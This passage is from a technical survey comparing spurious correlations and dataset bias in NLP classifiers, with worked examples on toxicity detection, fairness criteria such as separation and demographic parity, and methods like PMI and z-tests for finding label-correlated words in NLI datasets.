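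The task doesn't determine whether a spurious word is socially harmless. The words that Wang and Culotta ranked as most likely to be spurious included "Russian" in film reviews and "girl" and "boy" in book reviews. In toxic comments, the top five were "intelligence", "parasites", "sucking", "mongering" and "lifetime", none of which names a demographic group. Removing likely spurious words improved accuracy by up to 20% on what they call the "minority group" of toxic comments, meaning sentences in which a word misleads the classifier. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the classifier became fairer to a minority of people.

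### Four hard cases

The identity term fits most definitions of both problems, so it is a poor test of whether they are the same. The cases in the following table distinguish the two problems better. The "Spielberg" case assumes that his films really are better liked than most.

| Definition | "Spielberg" and praise | Dialect and mistaken toxicity labels | A rare group, no skewed words | Gender and profession |
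|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: the feature doesn't affect the label | Yes | Yes for true toxicity, no for the recorded label | No | Yes |
| Spurious: the correlation fails on new data | Only if his reputation changes | Only with different annotators | No | Not while the pattern lasts |
| Spurious: any single feature that predicts the label | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Selection bias | Only if the sample is unrepresentative | No | If the group is more common in use | No |
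| Labelling bias | No | Yes | No | No |
| Social bias, if a model's errors follow the pattern | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lexical bias | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A word can be spurious even when no group is affected. A random sample of all film reviews would still contain the correlation between "Spielberg" and praise, so the name is spurious in the causal sense. Such a sample has no selection bias, and its labels can all be correct. Lexical bias is the only kind of bias that certainly applies.

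**Biased labels.** Suppose that 10% of tweets are truly toxic in both African American English (AAE) and other varieties of English, but annotators also mark 20% of the harmless AAE tweets as toxic. The recorded toxicity rate for AAE is then 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 28%. Dialect doesn't predict true toxicity here, but it is a cause of the recorded label, because annotators reacted to it. Whether the correlation is spurious in the causal sense therefore depends on whether "label" means true toxicity or the annotators' judgment. The correlation also holds in any test set that similar annotators labelled, so a model that penalizes the dialect will score better there.

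Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested whether methods developed for tasks such as NLI could repair a problem of this kind. Using about 86,000 tweets, they compared several filtering and training methods with a simple form of relabelling. GPT-3 rewrote each toxic-labelled AAE tweet in a variety of English more typical of white users, and if a classifier judged the rewrite harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

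| Training data or method | False alarms on AAE tweets (%) | Flagged tweets by white authors (%) | Flagged tweets by African American authors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8 | 7.2 | 12.6 |
| Training against the dialect cue | 16.1 | 7.5 | 12.6 |
| Only the examples hardest for a model | 13.7 | 6.4 | 11.7 |
| Relabelled data | 12.7 | 6.9 | 10.6 |

Relabelling did best, although it beat the hardest-examples method by only one point in the first column. That column is also hard to interpret because the test labels have the same bias as the training labels. The other two columns avoid this problem by using tweets from people who reported their own race. Relabelling reduced the gap between the groups from 5.4 to 3.7 points, while the hardest-examples method reduced it only to 5.3. These tweets have no toxicity labels, so the comparison assumes that both groups write toxic tweets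 equally often.

A dataset can mention a group too rarely for a classifier to learn which comments attack it. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 invented comments mention a small group, and that 5 of them are toxic. The likelihood ratio of the group's name is (5/1,000) / (45/9,000) = 1, so the name gets no weight. A slur used only against this group might appear in two or three comments, too few for a reliable weight, and the classifier will probably miss attacks that depend on the slur. This is not a spurious correlation under any of the definitions, because the classifier fails for lack of information. Balancing the data may not help. When Serrano and colleagues reweighted datasets to balance their words, they included only words that appeared at least 100 times.

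The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) has a measure for this kind of gap. It compares each group's share of a dataset with its share of the population:

B = Σ P(group in data) × ln( P(group in data) / P(group in population) )

The result is 0 when each group's share of the dataset matches its share of the population. It is about 0.15 for a dataset that is 78.1% male and 21.9% female, compared with a population that is 51.2% male and 48.8% female. The formula doesn't include the labels, so it can detect a missing group that wouldn't show up in word-label counts. But the result would also be 0 if a group were equally rare in the data and the population. The sample would then be representative, but the classifier could still perform badly on that group.

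Bell and Wang attribute some failures of this kind to correlations that hold for only part of the data, and they mention voice assistants that don't respond to certain accents. That explanation works when the model wrongly applies a pattern from the majority to everyone else. It doesn't cover a slur the model has learned nothing about.

Most nurses are women, and most chief executives of S&P 500 companies are men. A classifier that predicts professions from biographies can therefore gain accuracy by using "she" and "he", even though changing the pronoun would not change anyone's job. The correlation is spurious in the causal sense but generalizes well, so any objection to using it has to rest on a norm of fairness.

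Grunenwald and colleagues tested how strongly classifiers rely on gender in this task. Each classifier chose between a typically male and a typically female profession. The researchers selected training biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one source and 80% in another, then reversed the pattern in the test data. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way averaged 43% accuracy across ten pairs of professions. Accuracy was only 8% for attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are similar, but 77% for rappers and paralegals. The researchers had also made a quarter of the labels wrong, which makes other cues less useful and reliance on gender more likely. The results show that a classifier can rely heavily on gender, but they don't show that the real pattern is unstable, because the reversal was artificial.

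Wang and colleagues discuss a classifier trained on law-school admissions, where gender may predict the outcome because earlier decisions were unfair. They list gender and race as spurious features and test scores as causal ones, and they call a feature spurious if replacing it would be unlikely to change the label. But if admissions officers did discriminate, changing an applicant's gender would have changed some decisions, so gender would be a cause of the recorded label. Gender would then not be spurious by their rule, even though discrimination is the best reason to keep gender out of the model.

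The constructed toxicity example may also belong with this case. Bell and Wang consider the correlation between mentions of minority groups and toxicity true, stable and non-spurious, because so much online abuse targets those groups. They still object to a model that uses it, because the model will penalize innocent mentions. If the 10,000 comments are a fair sample of a website, the data needs no correction, and the eleven-fold difference in false alarms comes from using an accurate statistic to judge individual comments.

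### Are the two terms synonyms?

Many researchers write as if spurious correlations and dataset bias were the same thing. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) defines dataset bias as superficial cues that are associated with a label in one dataset but "are not useful in general", which is how others define spurious correlations. Zhou and colleagues explicitly equate the two in their introduction.

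The best argument for this usage is that a learning algorithm treats both kinds of word the same way. "Spielberg" and the identity term got the same weight because they had the same likelihood ratio, regardless of the reasons behind the counts. A method that reduces the weight of one can therefore reduce the weight of the other without any information about who might be harmed. *CoBA* (2025) applies this idea by using one method of generating extra training texts to counter word-level correlations, gender bias and failures on new data.

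By this argument, some repairs can work for both problems, but the developer still has to decide which repair a dataset needs. In the dialect case, the labels were wrong, and correcting some of them worked better than the methods that left them unchanged. For the rare group, there is no weight to reduce. Zhou and colleagues conclude that biases in toxicity detection "might be different in nature" from the spurious associations in tasks like NLI, although they equated the terms at the start.

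### Is one the cause of the other?

On another view, bias is a flaw in how people collect or label data, and spurious correlations are the result. Ravuru and Srivastava describe annotation bias this way, citing Gardner and colleagues' model, in which a writer's habit of discarding certain examples creates a correlation. This view is useful because it points to causes people can change, such as the search terms that filled a dataset of abusive tweets with tweets about football.

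If the training data were a perfect sample of the texts a classifier will be used on, with correct labels, every correlation in them would also hold in use. A classifier that combined the evidence correctly would then not lose accuracy by relying on any of them. So if relying on a correlation does lower such a classifier's accuracy, the training data must have differed from the texts in use.

That argument is weaker than it seems, because the difference may not come from how the data was collected. Veitch and colleagues describe two ways an association can arise without one thing causing the other. In one, a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will correlate with quality because of the cutoff. In the other, people who review books are more cheerful than people who review clothing, and book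 buyers are also more likely to mark reviews as helpful. Cheerfulness and helpfulness would then correlate even in a dataset of every review. If the website later sold more clothing and fewer books, the correlation could change without any error in data collection.

Grunenwald and colleagues produced misleading cues in three ways: through skewed selection, through a common cause, and by having the label itself generate an irrelevant feature. They reversed each cue in the test data, so some loss of accuracy was certain. On the task of telling thrillers from romances, classifiers trained in the ordinary way did worst when the label generated the cue, with 15% accuracy, compared with 21% for skewed selection and 62% for a common cause.

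The causal view would be true by definition if collection bias included any difference between training data and later use, such as a future flop by Spielberg. But it would then no longer help a developer identify what went wrong. It would also leave out unfairness that doesn't depend on a change in the data, like the false alarms on the first of the two invented websites.

### Or do they overlap?

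The evidence best supports treating spurious correlations and dataset bias as different faults that often occur together. The first concerns whether a feature affects the label, and the second concerns whether the dataset matches an outside standard. One word can produce both problems, as "football" did in the tweets about sports commentators.

Distinguishing spurious correlations from dataset bias also matters when researchers measure them. Bias NLI uses sentence pairs to test language models for stereotypes. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* warns that the test's results may sometimes reflect known artifacts of NLI data more than social bias. A researcher who treated the two problems as one would have no reason to check which had caused a bad score.

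The main objection is that the distinction depends on how the terms are defined. Some researchers call a correlation spurious because using it does harm, so they consider the link between gender and profession both spurious and biased. Others call every informative word spurious, which makes the term equivalent to lexical bias. With definitions this broad, most of the disagreement about "Spielberg" and gender disappears. The case of the rare group doesn't depend on these definitions, because a classifier can fail the group's members even when no word in the data correlates with the label.

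## When fairness and robustness are the same requirement

In the constructed toxicity example, the classifier hid harmless comments with the identity term eleven times as often as other harmless comments, and it made more errors on a website where people used the term more. The difference in false alarms is a fairness problem, and the extra errors show a lack of robustness, the ability to stay accurate when the data change. Makar and D'Amour (2022) prove in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* that in some tasks a model with one kind of fairness is automatically robust to one kind of change. The result depends on how the labels and inputs came about, so it does not necessarily apply to toxicity data.

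### Separation, demographic parity and risk invariance

Let X be a text, Y its label and Z a group that the text may mention, with Y and Z each equal to 0 or 1. The model f gives the text a score f(X), such as the probability that a comment is toxic. A loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and a model's risk is its average loss. If every error has a loss of 1 and every correct answer a loss of 0, the risk is the error rate.

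| Criterion | Formal condition | Meaning for a toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | f(X) is independent of Z given Y | Harmless comments get the same range of scores whether or not they mention the group, and so do toxic ones |
| Demographic parity | f(X) is independent of Z | Comments that mention the group get the same range of scores as other comments, however many of each are toxic |
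| Risk invariance | The risk is the same for every dataset in a chosen family | The model does equally well however often toxic and harmless comments mention the group |

Equalized odds is the usual measure of separation. For yes-or-no decisions, it requires the same false-alarm rate and the same miss rate in both groups. The datasets in the last row's family differ only in how often each label occurs with each group. The overall share of toxic comments and the kind of text found in each combination of label and group stay fixed.

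Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments without an identity term and 30% of those with it. If 2% of harmless comments contain the term, the error rate on harmless comments is

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 30% = 5.5%

and if the share grows to 20%, it is

0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 30% = 10%

A classifier that wrongly flags 5.5% of both kinds of comment has a 5.5% error rate at either share. Equal error rates can also be high, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 30% of both kinds would be just as stable.

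### Why separation makes the risk constant

Makar and D'Amour's main example is a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as Z. In their causal graph, arrows run from pneumonia and sex to the image because both affect what it shows. A dashed line connects pneumonia and sex, which are correlated in the data although neither causes the other. They call such a task anti-causal because the model predicts a cause (the disease) from its effect (the image).

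1. Let R(y, z) be the model's average loss on examples with label y and group z. In this graph, changing how often a label and a group occur together does not change the inputs that each combination produces. R(y, z) is therefore the same for every dataset in the family.
2. The total risk is a weighted average of these losses:

   R = Σ P(y) × [ P(Z = 0 | y) × R(y, 0) + P(Z = 1 | y) × R(y, 1) ], summed over both labels

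3. Under separation, examples with the same label have the same distribution of scores in both groups. The loss depends only on the score and the label, so R(y, 0) = R(y, 1). Call this common value R(y).
4. The two weights inside the brackets add up to 1, so the total becomes R = Σ P(y) × R(y).
5. P(Z | y), the only quantity that varies within the family, no longer appears. The risk is therefore constant.

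The graph matters only in step 1. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) define the same family of distributions without a graph, by holding P(Y) and P(X | Y, Z) fixed while P(Z | Y) varies. The proof works for any data that change in this way, and the graph is a reason to expect that real data will.

### What holds in the other direction

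A risk-invariant model doesn't have to satisfy separation. Makar and D'Amour use logarithmic loss, which is −ln(1 − p) for a harmless comment with score p. Suppose every harmless comment without the identity term scores 0.20, while half of those with it score 0 and the other half 0.36. Both groups then have an average loss of 0.223, so changing the term's frequency doesn't change the risk. But a website that hides everything above 0.30 would hide half of the harmless comments with the term and none of the others. This can't happen when the loss is the error rate, because a yes-or-no classifier's risk stays constant across the whole family only if its false-alarm and miss rates are equal between groups.

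Makar and D'Amour's converse applies only to the best risk-invariant model. It also assumes that the label affects the input only through some part of it, X\*, which the group does not influence and which a model could in principle extract. They show that the best risk-invariant model then predicts P(Y = 1 | X\*). When label and group are uncorrelated, traces of the group do not help prediction, so no model can have lower risk on such data than this one. Its risk is the same throughout the family, so a risk-invariant model with lower risk anywhere in the family would also need lower risk on the uncorrelated data. The model satisfies separation because X\* is independent of the group given the label.

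Enforcing separation as a fairness criterion generally reduces accuracy on the training data, because the most accurate model for that data generally uses traces of the group and violates separation. But a developer who already wants constant risk loses no further accuracy by requiring separation.

The assumption about X\* is plausible for pneumonia, which looks much the same in men and women. Makar and D'Amour mention heart conditions as an exception, because these conditions produce different electrocardiograms in children and adults. Abusive language is probably another exception, because people use different slurs against different groups.

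### The conflict with demographic parity

If comments about one group are more often toxic, a model that satisfies separation will flag them more often. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) reports that annotators labelled about 28% of comments about Black people in the Civil Comments dataset as toxic, compared with 11% of comments overall. A classifier that caught 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, whatever group they mentioned, would flag 26% of the comments about Black people and 13% of all comments. To satisfy demographic parity, it would have to miss more toxic comments about Black people or flag more harmless comments about others.

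Makar and D'Amour prove that the best risk-invariant model violates demographic parity whenever label and group are correlated. Researchers still use demographic parity to assess toxicity classifiers. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) scores 56 language models by how differently they label 1,000 comments that mention Black people and 1,000 that mention white people. A small difference indicates fairness only if the two sets of comments are about equally toxic.

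Makar and D'Amour also tested their results on 21,232 X-ray studies. They chose training images so that 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men, then varied both shares together from 10% to 95% across six test sets. An ordinary neural network performed best on data like its training set, but its performance fell the most as the pattern weakened and reversed. Models with smaller violations of equalized odds had losses that varied less across the test sets, but smaller violations of demographic parity didn't bring the same benefit.

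The method that enforced separation directly did worse than one that reweighted the examples to make sex and pneumonia uncorrelated. The direct method compares men and women with the same diagnosis within each small batch of training images. Given the study's proportions, a batch of 64 would contain about two men with pneumonia, which makes the comparison very noisy.

### When a reader supplies the label

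In *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) classify language tasks by whether the text or the label came first. A reviewer has an opinion before writing the review, so sentiment classification is anti-causal, meaning that the label causes the text. If other people read a finished text and label its author's intent, the text causes the label. Toxicity labels usually arise this way, since raters judge a finished comment by its likely effect on readers.

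When readers assign the labels, P(X | Y, Z) depends on both what people write and how readers judge it, so there is less reason to expect it to stay fixed. Suppose readers mark half of all heated comments as toxic and no calm ones, whichever group a comment mentions. Of 100 comments about group A, 40 are heated, compared with 10 of 100 about group B. A classifier that hides every heated comment would wrongly hide 20 of the 80 harmless comments about A (25%) and 5 of the 95 about B (5%). It violates separation even though it ignores the group's name and readers apply the same standard to both groups. If discussions about A later became as calm as those about B, the classifier's false-alarm rate for A would also fall to 5%. A change in P(Z | Y) alone could not cause that drop.

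Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that when the input causes the label and groups differ in their inputs, even the best possible predictor is not guaranteed to satisfy separation (equal error rates across groups). A difference in error rates is therefore not enough to show that a toxicity classifier uses a shortcut, though the difference may still be unfair to the people whose comments are removed.

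A model is counterfactually invariant if changing Z alone would not change its predictions. Veitch and colleagues derive the pattern, which they call a signature, that such a model's scores must show. The signature depends on how the data arose.

| How the data arose | Signature of an invariant model |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | Separation |
| The text causes the label, and Z and the label share a common cause | Demographic parity |
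| The text causes the label, and Z is linked to the label only through the selection of examples | Separation |

The last row also requires a purely spurious association. The middle row fits the earlier example of book buyers, who write more cheerful reviews than clothing buyers and also vote "helpful" more freely. Gloomy reviews then come more often from the clothing section, where a review has to be better to get the same votes. A model that scored reviews only on writing quality would violate separation because, by ignoring cheerfulness, it would score gloomy reviews higher than cheerful ones with equal votes.

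To test the theory, Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Amazon clothing reviews with a penalty for differences between groups' scores. A marginal penalty compares the groups' scores across all examples, which encourages demographic parity, while a conditional penalty compares them only among examples with the same label, which encourages separation. In one test, where the star rating causes the text, they altered common words such as "the" to carry an irrelevant signal. Reversing that signal changed 1.4% of predictions with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the best marginal one. In a more natural test, where the product category was the label and sentiment was irrelevant, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

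The conditional penalty also greatly improved worst-group accuracy in MultiNLI, where the label came before the hypothesis, while the marginal penalty did not improve it. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every example the same label, which satisfies separation perfectly but reduces worst-group accuracy to zero.

A signature is necessary for invariance but doesn't guarantee it. For example, if half of the comments about each of two groups are heated, a model could flag the heated comments about group A and the calm ones about group B. It would flag 50% of both, as demographic parity requires, yet swapping the groups' names would reverse every prediction. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) uses similar constructions to dispute a claim that the two criteria are equivalent. Veitch and colleagues also assume that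 the part of the text Z does not influence is statistically independent of Z, apart from the links in their graphs. In the earlier example, the heated comments about group A break that assumption, and the classifier has neither signature.

The direction of causation also affects whether balancing repairs both problems. Schrouff and colleagues selected training examples so that label and group were independent, then tested the models on data without the misleading association. In an anti-causal image task, accuracy on the worst group rose from 38.0% to 83.6%, and the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.54 to 0.02. When the task was to predict the helpfulness of Amazon reviews, where the text causes the label, the gap fell from 0.54 to 0.06, but overall accuracy rose only from 55.8% to 58.3%. Balancing can make the useful part of a review depend on the irrelevant factor, for the same reason that,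 among reviews with equal votes, gloomy ones are better written. Adding the marginal penalty then removes useful information, and the penalty worked better on unbalanced data.

### Matching the criterion to the flaw in the data

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) extends this approach to three ways a dataset can misrepresent the world. It starts from counterfactual fairness, which is counterfactual invariance applied to a protected characteristic such as race. Its examples concern crime, medical tests and loans, so the text examples in the table are illustrations that don't come from the paper.

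| Flaw in the data | Example in text | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error: the group affects the recorded label but not the true one | Annotators mark harmless tweets in one dialect as toxic | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | A dataset keeps every toxic comment about one group but few harmless ones | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the input | A search collects comments about one group by their wording | Calibration |

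Calibration here means that the same share of flagged comments is toxic in each group, and the same is true of the comments the model passes. The equivalences hold only if the association between label and group is purely spurious and the causal graph is "faithful", meaning that no effects happen to cancel exactly. Faithfulness rules out coincidences like the model that flags heated comments about one group and calm comments about another.

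Recorded labels can mislead an audit when they contain measurement error, as in that row of the table. In the earlier dialect example, annotators' mistakes raised the recorded toxicity rate for African American English from 10% to 28%. A perfect classifier would flag 10% of tweets in each dialect and satisfy demographic parity. Measured against the recorded labels, it would catch all of the tweets labeled toxic in other dialects but only 10 of every 28 in African American English. An auditor who relied on equalized odds would therefore judge the classifier unfair even though its predictions were correct.

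Anthis and Veitch tested the equivalences on census income data, not text, with a simulated protected group. Each counterfactually fair model came within half a percentage point of satisfying its matching criterion and missed the other two by much more. Under measurement error, the fair model was 82.0% accurate on unbiased data, compared with 80.3% for a model that used group membership. Under selection on the input, the two were equally accurate. The approach also requires a clear definition of what it means to change the group. You can swap the name of a group that a text mentions, but it is less clear how to change the writer's race. Anthis and Veitch ask whether to imagine different parents, a different neighbourhood or a different education, and leave the question open.

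### A test on toxic comments

Adragna and colleagues tested whether invariant risk minimization (IRM), the training method that penalizes unstable cues, also makes a toxicity classifier fairer. They built two training sets and a test set from Civil Comments. Of the comments that mentioned a group, 80% were toxic in one training set, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set. In every set, half of the comments were toxic and half mentioned the group. The classifiers were logistic regressions on numerical representations of the comments. In the table, "NeuroDiverse" covers comments about mental illness and intellectual or learning disabilities, and the equalized-odds gap is the average of the differences in false-alarm and miss rates. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

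| Group | Training method | Accuracy, training-like data | Accuracy, reversed data | Equalized-odds gap | 0.75 × gap | Actual loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Ordinary | 85.3 | 48.2 | 49.6 | 37.2 | 37.1 |
| Black | IRM | 80.6 | 58.1 | 29.8 | 22.4 | 22.5 |
| Muslim | Ordinary | 84.7 | 48.6 | 48.8 | 36.6 | 36.1 |
| Muslim | IRM | 81.1 | 57.0 | 32.5 | 24.4 | 24.1 |
| LGBTQ | Ordinary | 84.4 | 55.7 | 38.2 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
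| LGBTQ | IRM | 78.7 | 60.5 | 23.6 | 17.7 | 18.2 |
| NeuroDiverse | Ordinary | 83.0 | 63.0 | 26.9 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| NeuroDiverse | IRM | 80.3 | 62.5 | 25.0 | 18.8 | 17.8 |

For three of the four groups, IRM improved both fairness and accuracy on the reversed data. The last two columns show how closely the two are connected. The share of harmless comments that mention the group rises from an average of 15% in training to 90% in the test, and the share of toxic comments that don't mention it rises by the same amount. By the risk formula in Makar and D'Amour's proof, accuracy should therefore fall by 0.75 times the equalized-odds gap. The actual drop is within one percentage point of that prediction in every row.

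The results match closely because the researchers selected comments by label and group. This changes P(Z | Y) without changing P(X | Y, Z), so the proof's condition held even though readers had supplied the labels. The results don't show that fairness and robustness would go together if a real website changed. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) warns that a fairness repair made on a training set may fail on data with a different distribution.

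IRM's advantage probably came from a new shortcut, comment length. Adragna and colleagues replaced each comment's representation with either the sum or the average of its word vectors. The two point in the same direction, but only the sum also reflects the comment's length. IRM scored 62.3% on the reversed data with sums and 50%, which is chance, with averages. Using length is fairer than using a group's name, but length has little to do with toxicity and would be less useful on Twitter, where posts have a length limit. The researchers also used the reversed test data to choose the training settings, so the scores are probably higher than a developer without such data could expect.

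### A claim of general equivalence

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, makes the much broader claim that spurious correlations, unfairness, class imbalance and changes in group sizes can produce the same measurable damage. Mehta defines bias as I(Ŷ; A | Y), the information that a model's decision Ŷ gives about an attribute A once the true label Y is known. This is zero exactly when the decisions satisfy separation, so it is a reasonable common measure. The main theorem goes further and states that if two problems have nearly equal bias and enough overlap in their inputs, a model's worst-group accuracy must be nearly equal on both.

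A simple case contradicts the theorem. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for every label and group in one problem, and 60% of the time in another. Its bias is zero in both, so the theorem implies equal worst-group accuracy, but the accuracies differ by 30 points. The inputs of the two problems can overlap by as much as 70%, far above the 20% that Mehta suggests as a typical minimum. The error seems to be in the proof, which replaces a bound that depends on the overlap with one that shrinks to zero with the difference in bias, without a valid justification.

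Mehta's formula for converting a spurious correlation into an imbalance between labels also fails for rare words. In the constructed toxicity data, the ratio of toxic to harmless comments among those containing the identity term is 1, but the formula gives 0.16.

The experiments don't support the claim either. The theorem requires both problems to have the same kind of input, but Mehta pairs photographs of celebrities with online comments and with census records. For the photographs and comments, one table reports a difference of 5.1 points in worst-group accuracy, while the baseline results give differences of 10.1 to 11.7 points for all four training methods. Mehta also reports a worst-group accuracy of about 78% for a model trained on the photographs and applied to the census records without retraining, but does not explain how a network built for images could take a table of incomes and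 occupations as input.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) makes a more defensible general connection between fairness and robustness. An expert draws a causal diagram of the task and decides which pathways are fair. The fairest model is then the one that would perform best on data without the unfair pathways, so fairness becomes robustness to their removal. However, such data may not exist, and two experts who disagree about which pathways are fair will choose different models.

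## Finding words that correlate with labels

To test a model for separation or demographic parity, a developer first has to choose a feature. Identity terms are obvious candidates, but few people would think to check whether the word "cat" predicts that two sentences contradict each other. Several methods find such words by searching a labelled dataset before anyone trains a classifier on it.

### Pointwise mutual information

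Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label)) ] = log [ P(label | word) / P(label) ]

The second form compares the label's frequency given the word with its base rate, on a logarithmic scale. An uninformative word has a PMI of 0. With base-2 logarithms, a PMI of 1 means the label is twice as common among examples with the word as it is overall.

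Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find the words most strongly associated with each label in SNLI and MultiNLI hypotheses. They inferred from these words how the crowd workers had probably written the hypotheses.

| Label | Words with high PMI | Probable habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, least | Replace "dog" with "animal", or an exact number with "at least" |
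| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite, because | Add a plausible detail or a reason |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, nothing, sleeping, cat | Deny the premise, or change what someone is doing |

Words other than negations also correlate with the contradiction label. SNLI's premises are photo captions, most of which describe an activity, and a worker can contradict almost any activity by writing that the person is asleep. "Cat" probably ranks high because so many of the photos show dogs. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently found much the same words in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Later papers, including *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, used "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" from Gururangan and colleagues' results to define the negation groups in MultiNLI.

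The workers may have picked up some of these habits from their instructions. SNLI's guidelines gave the sample premise "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as an entailed hypothesis and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a neutral one. In the dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment, and purpose clauses became signs of neutrality. Proebsting and Poliak found that "there" predicted the label in hypotheses written by language models, and they suggest that the models likewise copied it from the examples in their prompts.

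Length predicts the label too. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Deleting words from the premise is a quick way to write an entailed hypothesis, and 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

*IndoNLI* (2021), which introduced an Indonesian NLI dataset, provides some evidence that these patterns come from the writers rather than the task. The three words with the highest PMI for contradiction were all negations when lay people wrote the hypotheses, but only one of the top three was a negation when experts wrote them.

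### Why rare words rank too high

PMI depends only on proportions, so it treats a word that occurs five times like one that occurs 5,000 times. In Poliak and colleagues' counts from SNLI, "nobody" occurs 52 times, always in contradictions, and "opposing" occurs five times, always in entailments. If the three labels are equally common, both words have the maximum PMI of log₂ 3, or about 1.58. But a word that occurs five times and is unrelated to the labels has a 1 in 81 chance of appearing with the same label every time. Among 1,000 such words, about 12 would reach the maximum by chance.

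Researchers usually deal with this by choosing a cut-off. Poliak and colleagues ignored words that occurred fewer than five times. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every word-label count before calculating PMI, which pulls rare words strongly towards zero. A cut-off that is too low lets in a lot of noise. *Less Learn Shortcut* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2022) called a word biased if it occurred at least three times and at least 80% of its examples had the same label. In a Chinese dataset of 238,766 question pairs, labelled by whether the two questions mean the same thing, this rule flagged 27% of the vocabulary, and 41% of the training examples contained a flagged word. Many of these words probably qualified by chance. With two equally common labels, an uninformative word that occurs three times has a 25% chance of meeting the rule, and one that occurs five times has a 38% chance.

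Gardner and colleagues replaced the cut-offs with a significance test. Suppose that a word is uninformative, so that each of its examples has the label with probability p₀. If the word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those examples has the label, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

The denominator is the standard deviation of p̂ for an uninformative word, so z is the distance from chance measured in standard deviations.

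Suppose that p₀ is 0.5 and the observed share is 0.556, as the mildly biased writer in their model of data collection would produce. For a single word, a one-sided test at the 0.01 level requires a z of 2.33. But SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and testing each of them at that level would flag about 280 even if none were informative. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.01 / 28,000, or about 0.00000036, which requires a z of 4.96. Solving for n gives

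n = (4.96 × 0.5 / 0.056)² ≈ 1,960

A word with an observed share of 0.556 therefore needs about 2,000 occurrences to pass the test, compared with about 430 without the correction. Because the observed share varies around the true one, a word whose true share is 0.556 has only about an even chance of passing with 2,000 occurrences.

The table below compares the measures on three words from Poliak and colleagues' counts and one invented common word. It assumes the three labels are equally common.

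| Word | Occurrences | Share with the favoured label | PMI | PMI after adding 100 | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opposing | 5 | 100% | 1.58 | 0.05 | 3.2 |
| nobody | 52 | 100% | 1.58 | 0.37 | 10.2 |
| sleeping | 108 | 88% | 1.40 | 0.52 | 12.0 |
| (invented) | 10,000 | 40% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 14.1 |

The z for "opposing" is below 4.96, as it should be. But the invented word has the highest z of all, even though it raises the label's frequency only from 33% to 40%.

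### What the test found in SNLI

Gardner and colleagues found far more skewed words in SNLI than a ranking by PMI would suggest. The words "for" and "to" have the highest z-scores for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment. These words fit the habits Gururangan and colleagues described, since workers add purposes ("to catch a stick") to make a hypothesis neutral. They are also so common that slight skews produce high scores.

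A high z is strong evidence that a skew exists, but it doesn't measure how large the skew is. Gardner and colleagues note that a random sample of 24% of SNLI had many fewer words above the threshold than the full dataset. The sample reflected the same workers' habits and differed only in size. The method also counts a word twice if it appears twice in one example, even though the two appearances share a label and so aren't independent evidence. This probably inflates the scores of function words a little.

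Weak skews may still matter if models learn them. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to fine-tuned models and compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores for each label with the 50 lowest. They used each word once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise. On SNLI, the predicted probability differed between the two groups by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a similar dataset with about a hundredth as many examples, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points.

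Gardner and colleagues plausibly attribute the smaller effect on RTE to the dataset's smaller size, but they also used a different model for each dataset (ALBERT for SNLI and RoBERTa for RTE), so the comparison doesn't isolate size. They warn that a lone word is a very unnatural input and that the results may not fully reflect how a model treats the word in a sentence.

### Withholding what the task requires

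A partial-input test shows how accurate a classifier could be by combining words, which counting them one at a time doesn't show. The researcher removes a part of the input that the task requires, trains a new classifier on the rest, and compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. In NLI this usually means removing the premise, as Gururangan and colleagues did. Poliak and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

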